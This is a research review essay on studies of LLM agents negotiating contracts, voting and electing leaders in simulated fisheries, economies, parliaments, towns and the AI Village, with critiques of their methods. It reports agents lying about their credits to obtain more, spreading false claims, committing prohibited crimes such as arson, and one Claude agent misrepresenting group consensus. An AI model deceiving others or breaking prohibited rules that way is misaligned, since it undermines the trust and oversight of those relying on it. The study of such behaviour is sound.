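Contracts can include the payments that Ali's agents could not make. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), one agent proposes a contract that attaches payments to certain actions, and the others accept or reject it. These agents learned by trial and error and did not use language models. The paper contrasts such contracts with agreements that commit agents to actions without payments. Each agent accepts such an agreement only if it gains individually, so the group may miss the outcome with the highest total. In Ali's sample game, allowing payments could raise the total reachable by unanimous vote from 169 points to 181.

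Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, gave GPT-4 agents contracts of this kind, which they call commitment devices. In one game, two shops each choose a low or a high price. They earn $20 each if both choose low and $10 each if both choose high. If they choose differently, the shop with the high price earns $30 and the other earns nothing. Without a contract, a shop earns $10 more by choosing the high price, whatever the other shop does.

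A fine of more than $10, paid to the other shop, makes breaking the agreement less profitable than cooperating. A GPT-4 agent proposed a fine of $15. A shop that broke the agreement would then keep $15 of its $30, less than the $20 it would earn by cooperating.

In the main experiments, the software chose one agent at random each round to propose the size of the fine, and the others voted. Yan and colleagues say the contracts needed unanimous consent, and the instructions for their apple-picking game match this, but the sample instructions for their public goods game require only a majority. Agents could still break an accepted contract, and the software then transferred the payment automatically.

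| Game | Total reward without contracts | Total reward with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 60 |
| Public goods | 60 | 84 |
| Apple picking | 10.32 | 13.72 |

The first gain is hard to interpret because, with the sample shop payoffs, cooperation could at most double the total, from $20 to $40. In the public goods game, everyone contributed fully in 80% of runs. But in one run, an agent refused contracts and contributed nothing, and the others copied it until the group stopped using contracts.

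The apple game is the most similar to the fishery. Four agents pick apples that regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and the contract fines anyone who picks where apples are sparse. The apples lasted 18 rounds on average with contracts and 13 without, though Yan and colleagues ran each version only five times. When only half of the agents could sign contracts, those agents earned more than the others, who picked more aggressively. Unanimous consent among the signers therefore did not protect the apples from the other agents.

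### A contract negotiated in words

In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (2023), Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues at MIT and UC Berkeley let two agents write their own contracts in the game Minecraft. Both agents had to agree to a contract, and a separate judge component ruled on it. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary.

In the published negotiation, an agent called Gizmo values each of 12 pieces of iron at 4 emeralds, and another called Glitch values each of 6 diamonds at 5 emeralds. They quickly agree that Gizmo will mine the iron and Glitch the diamonds, which is worth 48 emeralds to Gizmo and 30 to Glitch. The rest of the conversation is about how much Gizmo should pay Glitch.

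Gizmo offers 10 emeralds, and Glitch asks for 14, wrongly claiming that this would leave them with equal totals. Gizmo then offers 9, which would give each of them 39. Glitch asks for 11 because diamonds take more effort to mine, and Gizmo accepts. Gizmo ends up with 37 emeralds and Glitch with 41. Their combined total is 78 whatever the payment, so the bargaining changes only how they divide the gain.

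Agents in this setting reached the best total outcome under both contracts that Yocum and colleagues tested, but not without one. In another setting, agents collected mushrooms that regrew only if someone kept a river clean. Contracts improved the result here too, and the agents did best when each kept the same job throughout. These tests had only two agents, though, and unanimity is much easier to reach between two agents than in a fishing community.

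### Open proposals and unanimous acceptance

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, ran a larger test that included contracts, using six models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents played four games in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but all would gain if everyone cooperated.

1. Every agent proposes a contract that sets payments for particular actions.
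2. The agents hold an approval vote, in which each can support as many proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and the software breaks ties at random.
3. Each agent decides whether to accept the winning contract, which takes effect only if everyone accepts.
4. The agents choose their actions, and the contract adjusts their points.

One of the games shows how a contract can make cooperation worthwhile. Three players each have 1 point to keep or contribute. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally, so a player who contributes 1 point gets only 0.5 back. Suppose a contract makes each player pay 0.3 points to every other player who contributes. A contributor still loses 0.5 points but now receives 0.6 from the other two, so each player does better by contributing, whatever the others do. If all three contribute, the payments cancel out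 and each player ends up with 1.5 points, compared with 1 if nobody contributes.

Tewolde and colleagues scored the results so that 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperates. The average score was 0.07 with no mechanism to support cooperation, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 when agents could let a mediator act for them, and 0.80 with contracts. The score with contracts rose to almost 1 when the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common.

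In CoopEval, all agents usually approved at least one proposed contract, and they accepted the winning contract even more often. This is very different from the missed deals in Ali's games. One likely reason is that every agent could propose a contract, so one good proposal was often enough. The contracts could also include payments, so the results don't show how much the open agenda helped.

Unanimous consent did not protect every agent from a bad result, since a veto helps only if the agent recognizes a bad deal. In the three-player game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's average has a large margin of error, but Tewolde and colleagues note that the model was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

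Contracts were also less helpful in a game where players want to cooperate as long as they expect the others to. The average payoff was 4.3 out of 5 with contracts, 3.7 without any help, and at least 4.7 with each of the other methods. Faulkner and colleagues' theory suggests that the fishery is partly a problem of this kind, so a simple shared plan may sometimes work better than a complicated contract.

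None of these comparisons isolates the effect of consent. Tewolde and colleagues did not test the same contracts without a vote, so the gain may come mostly from the payments. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post about the study, Tewolde acknowledges that the success of contracts may depend on how the agents propose and choose them.

### A binding quota against an elected leader

None of the studies covered here compares a binding, unanimously agreed catch quota with an elected leader in the same simulation. AgentElect has elected leaders but no enforcement. Rehm's fishery has enforced laws, but these need only a majority to pass, and the agents don't elect a leader. CoopEval requires everyone's consent but has no shared stock that can collapse.

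With a few changes, AgentElect could provide the comparison. In some groups, an elected leader would set the quota. In others, any agent could propose a quota, which would take effect only if all eight agents accepted it. Both kinds of group would need to be tested with quotas that the software enforces and with quotas that are only advice. Otherwise, unanimous agreement might produce better results than an elected leader only because the agreed quota was enforced and the leader's was not.

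Unanimity would probably become harder to reach in larger groups. If each agent independently has a 90% chance of accepting a quota, all eight agents in a group accept it 43% of the time, and all twenty in a larger group only 12% of the time. A majority of the eight would accept it more than 99% of the time. Copies of one model may agree more often than independent agents would.

The agreement would also need to cover changes in the stock. Otherwise, one member could veto a lower quota if the stock shrank. The agents could avoid this by agreeing at the start on the formula for the sustainable share, which the software could then use to recalculate the quota each month without another vote.

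## Elections in simulated states and long-running agent communities

In the fisheries, agents vote on who leads, how much to catch and sometimes who must leave. Other researchers have built simulated states and towns where agents also vote on taxes, constitutions and projects, in some cases for days. With these broader powers, some agents form a majority and keep the leader's job to themselves, some approve nearly everything, and some never vote.

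These cases are weak evidence about the effect of voting. Most have no comparison group under the same conditions without a vote, and several have only one run reported in detail. If a town votes often and prospers, the votes may have helped, or the model behind its agents may produce both the voting and the prosperity.

### Workers who elect a tax planner

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy with agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker has an occupation, a fixed level of skill and an opinion about taxes, and chooses how many hours to work each week. A planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the software divides the revenue equally among the workers. A tax year lasts 128 steps, which gives workers time to adjust their hours before the rates change again.

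The planner aims for high social welfare. Here, unlike in the fishery studies, social welfare is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income, so poorer workers count for more. A worker's utility rises with after-tax income and falls with hours worked. In some versions, it also falls if the worker is dissatisfied with its taxes.

In the election version, the workers vote on the planner every tax year, after each candidate publishes its reasoning and proposed rates. One sample candidate wants to lower the middle rates and raise the top one because this "keeps my reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter". Like the selfish candidates in AgentElect, it reveals its selfish motives to voters.

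In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other. Their utility stayed at around 8,000 each, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. Karten and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the masses", and it resembles the self-serving majorities in Hamman's experiment with people. But workers differ in skill, and the third might have had lower utility under any planner. Running the same three workers under a permanent planner would show how much of the gap came from the elections.

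In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year. Welfare jumped when a new planner introduced unusually good rates, and drifted when a poor policy won. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can outperform a fixed optimal tax when workers want different things. They also write that turnover "stabilizes long-run outcomes", which is hard to reconcile with welfare rising and falling as planners changed in this run.

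The benefit could come from trying many tax policies rather than from voting on them. In a separate test, a planner instructed to try new rates and then settle on the best ones reached 84.9% of the highest achievable welfare, compared with 77.9% without the instruction to explore and 63.0% without the instruction to settle. An electorate that replaces its planner nearly every year tries many policies but may be bad at keeping one that works. Researchers could test whether voting itself helps by replacing the planner by lottery every year and comparing the results.

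### A parliament with one electoral system

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulates a society of ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. DeepSeek-R1 plays most of the roles, and GPT-4o plays the mediator. The agents' backstories include traumas, hidden agendas and trigger words that can make them lose their composure. Over ten legislative sessions, they face a 40% budget shortfall and then a water shortage, along with rumours that a council member is diverting water to political allies.

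The researchers can change three features of this society:

- **Elections** use either first-past-the-post, a winner-takes-all system, or proportional representation.
- **The charter** is either minimal or a longer one that tells officials to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first.
- **Debate** is either free or led by the mediator, who looks for compromises.

These choices allow eight combinations. Srinivasan and Patapati report scores for three of them, all with first-past-the-post elections.

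| Measure | Minimal charter, free debate | Longer charter, free debate | Longer charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (lower is better) | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarization (lower is better) | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The electoral system never changes, so it can't explain these gains, which come from the longer charter and the mediator. The table doesn't show whether a mediator would help under the minimal charter.

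Under the minimal charter, one legislator threatened the others: "Pass this bill, or I'll gut your districts' projects one by one". With the longer charter and a mediator, the agents agreed on a wealth tax with independent audits and an expiry date.

However, the power-seeking score comes from software that searches the agents' speeches, bills and media reports for language such as proposals to ban the opposition from a debate. The officials' prompts include the longer charter, which might lead them to avoid such language without making them seek power less. Welfare and policy stability also improved, which suggests that more than the wording changed. Srinivasan and Patapati used few random seeds and advise caution.

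Their simulation could still test elections. Rerunning it with the same charter and mediator but with proportional representation would show whether the electoral system matters, and a version with appointed legislators would show whether elections matter at all.

### Votes on a dam, and corruption under three governments

*On the Democratic Society of LLM Agents* introduces De CivAI, a simulation whose problem is closer to the fishery's. A flood is coming, and agents with personalities, emotions and memories need to build a dam together. The dam would presumably also protect agents who didn't help, so each agent has some reason to leave the work to others. The agents discuss the threat, propose policies and vote on them.

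According to the abstract, this democratic process can significantly influence the agents' willingness to cooperate. But the process combines conversation, proposals and a vote, any of which might cause the change. Researchers could separate their effects by measuring willingness before the discussion, after it and after the vote. They would also need to check whether more willing agents actually build the dam.

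*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) compared whole systems of government. Its agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a court under one of three simplified templates, labelled communist, socialist and US federal. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the transcripts. A run counted as a failure if the judge found at least one sufficiently clear and serious abuse of power.

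| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The socialist template, which has an elected parliament and an electoral commission, had the fewest failures with the first two models, but the results don't show that elections were the reason. The US federal template has a president, a Senate and a House, yet most of its runs failed. The three templates also differ in their number of agents, their oversight bodies and who controls the economy. The researchers assigned every office at the start of a run and did not compare officials who face an election with those who don't.

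The scoring also makes failure more likely in longer transcripts. Suppose each segment of a transcript has a 0.5% chance of containing a flagged abuse. A run with 100 segments would then fail 39% of the time, and one with 200 segments 63% of the time, even if the agents behaved equally well in both. With only 8 to 12 runs for each combination of model and template, chance could also explain some of the smaller differences.

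### Five towns with a town hall

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe a much longer experiment by their company, Emergence AI. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents in roles such as explorer, conflict mediator and resource strategist. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had more than 120 software tools, which let them move around, talk, publish and govern. Some tools also let them punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

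An agent dies if its energy runs out, and it needs credits to recharge. Each agent starts with three credits. To earn more, agents present their recent achievements to each other and vote on who deserves a grant, so a popular agent is more likely to survive.

Agents can also propose laws at the town hall. A proposal passes if 70% of all agents support it, including the proposer, so in a town of ten the proposer needs six other votes. Proposals can amend the constitution, redistribute credits, create a new tool, or add or remove an agent. A separate administrator agent carries out those that pass.

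The table combines figures from the paper and from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own web report. "Crimes" are successful punches, thefts and arson.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98% yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 55–85% yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | 0 | Few proposals |
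| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 | No votes |
| All four models | 3 | 352 | 15 | Frequent disagreement |

The two accounts differ on voting in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues write that it had the highest participation of the five towns and a yes rate near 55%, the threshold below which they describe gridlock. Emergence AI reports that the Claude town had the highest participation and that the mixed town's yes rate fell within 55–85%, a range it considers healthy. DigiconAsia, a regional news site, reports that the mixed town rejected 37% of its proposals.

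### What 98% approval means

In the Claude town, 98% of individual votes were in favour, a figure some news reports have misread. Fortune (2026) describes all 332 votes as votes in favour, and DigiconAsia writes that agents approved 98% of the 58 proposals, or about 57. Passing 57 proposals would have required at least 342 yes votes under the original rule, but the town cast only about 325, enough to pass at most 54.

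The figure also overstates how united the town was. Nine agents besides the proposer could vote on each of the 58 proposals, and they cast 332 of the 522 possible votes (64%). A proposal passes automatically at the sixth yes vote, and the three examples in the published log all passed with exactly six. If six supporters vote before three opponents do, the record shows 100% approval.

Still, about seven no votes in 15 days is very few, given that agents were instructed to weigh each proposal and "not simply vote 'for' everything". Emergence AI suspects a "rubber-stamp dynamic". Ten copies of one model may agree because they reason alike or because they follow each other, as in the studies of conformity. The rules may also have encouraged yes votes. Agents have a need for "influence", which they can satisfy by getting proposals accepted, so each has a reason to vote for others' proposals in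 the hope that they will vote for its own.

Agents often discussed explicit vote trades but rarely completed them. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two deals. In one, two agents exchanged votes, and in the other, an agent accepted credits for its vote but returned them.

### Laws on paper and what followed

The Claude town passed twelve measures on its first day, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims must be testable. The number of new laws is weak evidence of their effect, though, and Akkil and colleagues didn't measure whether agents obeyed them.

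The town with the most laws also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, Claude agents begged others for credits, saying they had none and would shut down, though the software's records showed that they had some left. Another 11 suspicious messages came from two planned experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the town would react. The agents had voted for a law on testable claims that rewarded such experiments, which encouraged some of them to deceive the others.

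These counts need some caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged the suspicious messages before the researchers checked them. All 29 messages in the Claude town came from about six episodes, because one claim sent to five agents counts five times.

A vote can also pass without taking effect. The mixed town's three survivors approved the creation of a new agent called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but the software never created the agent. Meanwhile, the survivors spent several days on a welcome protocol and wrote Lux a letter. If the 70% rule counted only living agents, all three must have voted for the proposal, because two out of three is only 67%.

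An agent named Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Agents in Rehm's collapsing fishery also occasionally voted for their own removal.

### Why the towns don't test voting

All five towns had the same voting rules and town hall. Only the models differed, so comparing the towns can't show what effect voting had. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted and all died, but they also neglected the basic actions needed to survive, so voting might not have saved them.

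The results from the towns don't follow a simple pattern either. Agents in the Claude town voted constantly and had no crime, which fits the idea that self-government keeps order. But the mixed town lost seven of its ten agents even though they also voted often, while everyone in the Gemini town survived despite 683 crimes.

The mixed town gives some evidence that the model matters more than the law. All its agents lived under one constitution, but two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown by agent. Of two Claude agents, one committed three crimes, all after a Gemini agent had twice burned down its home, and the other committed none. The company's web report puts the town's total at 352 crimes, and neither account explains the difference.

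Agents' behaviour also seems to depend on which other models they live with. About 4.6% of Grok agents' actions were crimes when they lived only with each other, compared with 0.4% in the mixed town, although both towns had the same voting rules. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. The Grok agents' roles also differed, since Grok ran only three of the ten roles in the mixed town.

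The figures for each town come from one representative run. The researchers ran each version several times and report that the overall pattern stayed the same, but they make no causal claims about the models. Testing the effect of voting would need two towns with the same model, one with its town hall closed. Researchers could also give the Gemini town the 32 new articles from the Claude town's first day. If crime in the Gemini town stayed just as high, the laws probably weren't what kept the Claude town peaceful.

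### The AI Village elects a leader

AI Digest runs the AI Village, where agents from several companies share a group chat and work on real computers toward goals set by AI Digest's staff. On 5 January 2026, the staff asked the agents to elect a leader, who would choose the project for the week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote AI Digest's account of what happened, *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.

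GPT-5 planned an election with an online ballot form, but the form never went live. After the deadline, the agents held an approval vote in the chat instead. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received nine approvals. DeepSeek then won a runoff by seven votes to one, with none for the third candidate.

At least nine agents must have voted in the first round, and only eight votes were counted in the runoff, so the tie probably arose because nearly every agent approved of all three candidates. Approval voting works poorly when agents are reluctant to reject anyone. Once these agents could choose only one candidate, they showed a clear preference.

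DeepSeek chose to make an interactive fiction game. Over the next three days, the agents went through four rounds of fixes, and each of the first three left faults in place or introduced new ones. They released a working version about half an hour before the deadline.

The next day, the agents re-elected DeepSeek by nine votes to none, and its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, voted for it too. DeepSeek chose to build a knowledge base about the village. The agents put together 40 entries, but the finished archive was on DeepSeek's computer, which the others couldn't access. DeepSeek could work only with text, so it couldn't upload the file to Google Drive. It tried to post the archive in the chat in 12 pieces, but the chat cut off the first one.

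A different leader might have avoided that last problem, since the file would have been on another computer. Most of the other problems came from faulty code and checks that missed errors, and would probably have happened under any leader. No similar group attempted the same projects without a leader, so the week can't show whether the election helped.

### Agents that trained their own leader

In May 2026, AI Digest asked a small team of agents to make a leader by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. The team included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. These agents could shape their leader's character directly, while voters can usually choose only among existing candidates. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, a blog post by a staff member, reports that the agents made little use of this opportunity.

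Claude Opus 4.7 wanted to start with a very small model. Gemini suggested a larger one, and GPT-5.5 had not responded. Claude assumed that GPT-5.5 agreed, ignored Gemini's suggestion and told Kimi that the group had nearly reached consensus. Kimi then agreed. A vote before Claude's message to Kimi would have shown that only Claude clearly backed the plan.

The small model could only post messages in the chat. On the third day, staff told the team to fine-tune Kimi K2.6 instead. The agents trained it on just 22 examples, mostly to make it give instructions in a certain style, and then voted unanimously to keep a trial version. AI Digest attributes the vote partly to how the trial leader responded when staff mistakenly gave it another group's instructions. The leader calmly worked out the problem instead of making something up.

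The permanent leader started on 1 June and chose to build a dashboard of statistics about the village. According to an AI Digest summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team made more than 50 sets of changes in five days, and its automated tests covered all the code. The staff member's blog post describes the dashboard as working and roughly correct, except that it counted a human colleague as an AI model.

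The team had asked for a calm leader that built consensus, but the leader it got gave orders such as "NO pausing, NO searching, NO standing by". Although the followers could vote the leader out at any time, nobody called a vote, according to AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader*, a profile page that includes the leader's own notes.

The AI Village post suggests that the leader kept the other agents too busy to reflect on its leadership, and that they tended to go along with the group. They may also have been satisfied, since the project was going well and they praised the leader throughout. The right to remove a leader has little effect if no one thinks to use it. Staff could test this by scheduling a daily confidence vote, so that the agents would have to consider whether to keep the leader.

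The leader ran out of credits one afternoon, briefly leaving the team without one. The rest of the team reviewed each other's work and ran more tests until it came back. The rest of the village had no leader all week, but those agents are a poor comparison because they ran on other models and chose their own goals. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, expanded its collection of short philosophical fragments to 850,000.
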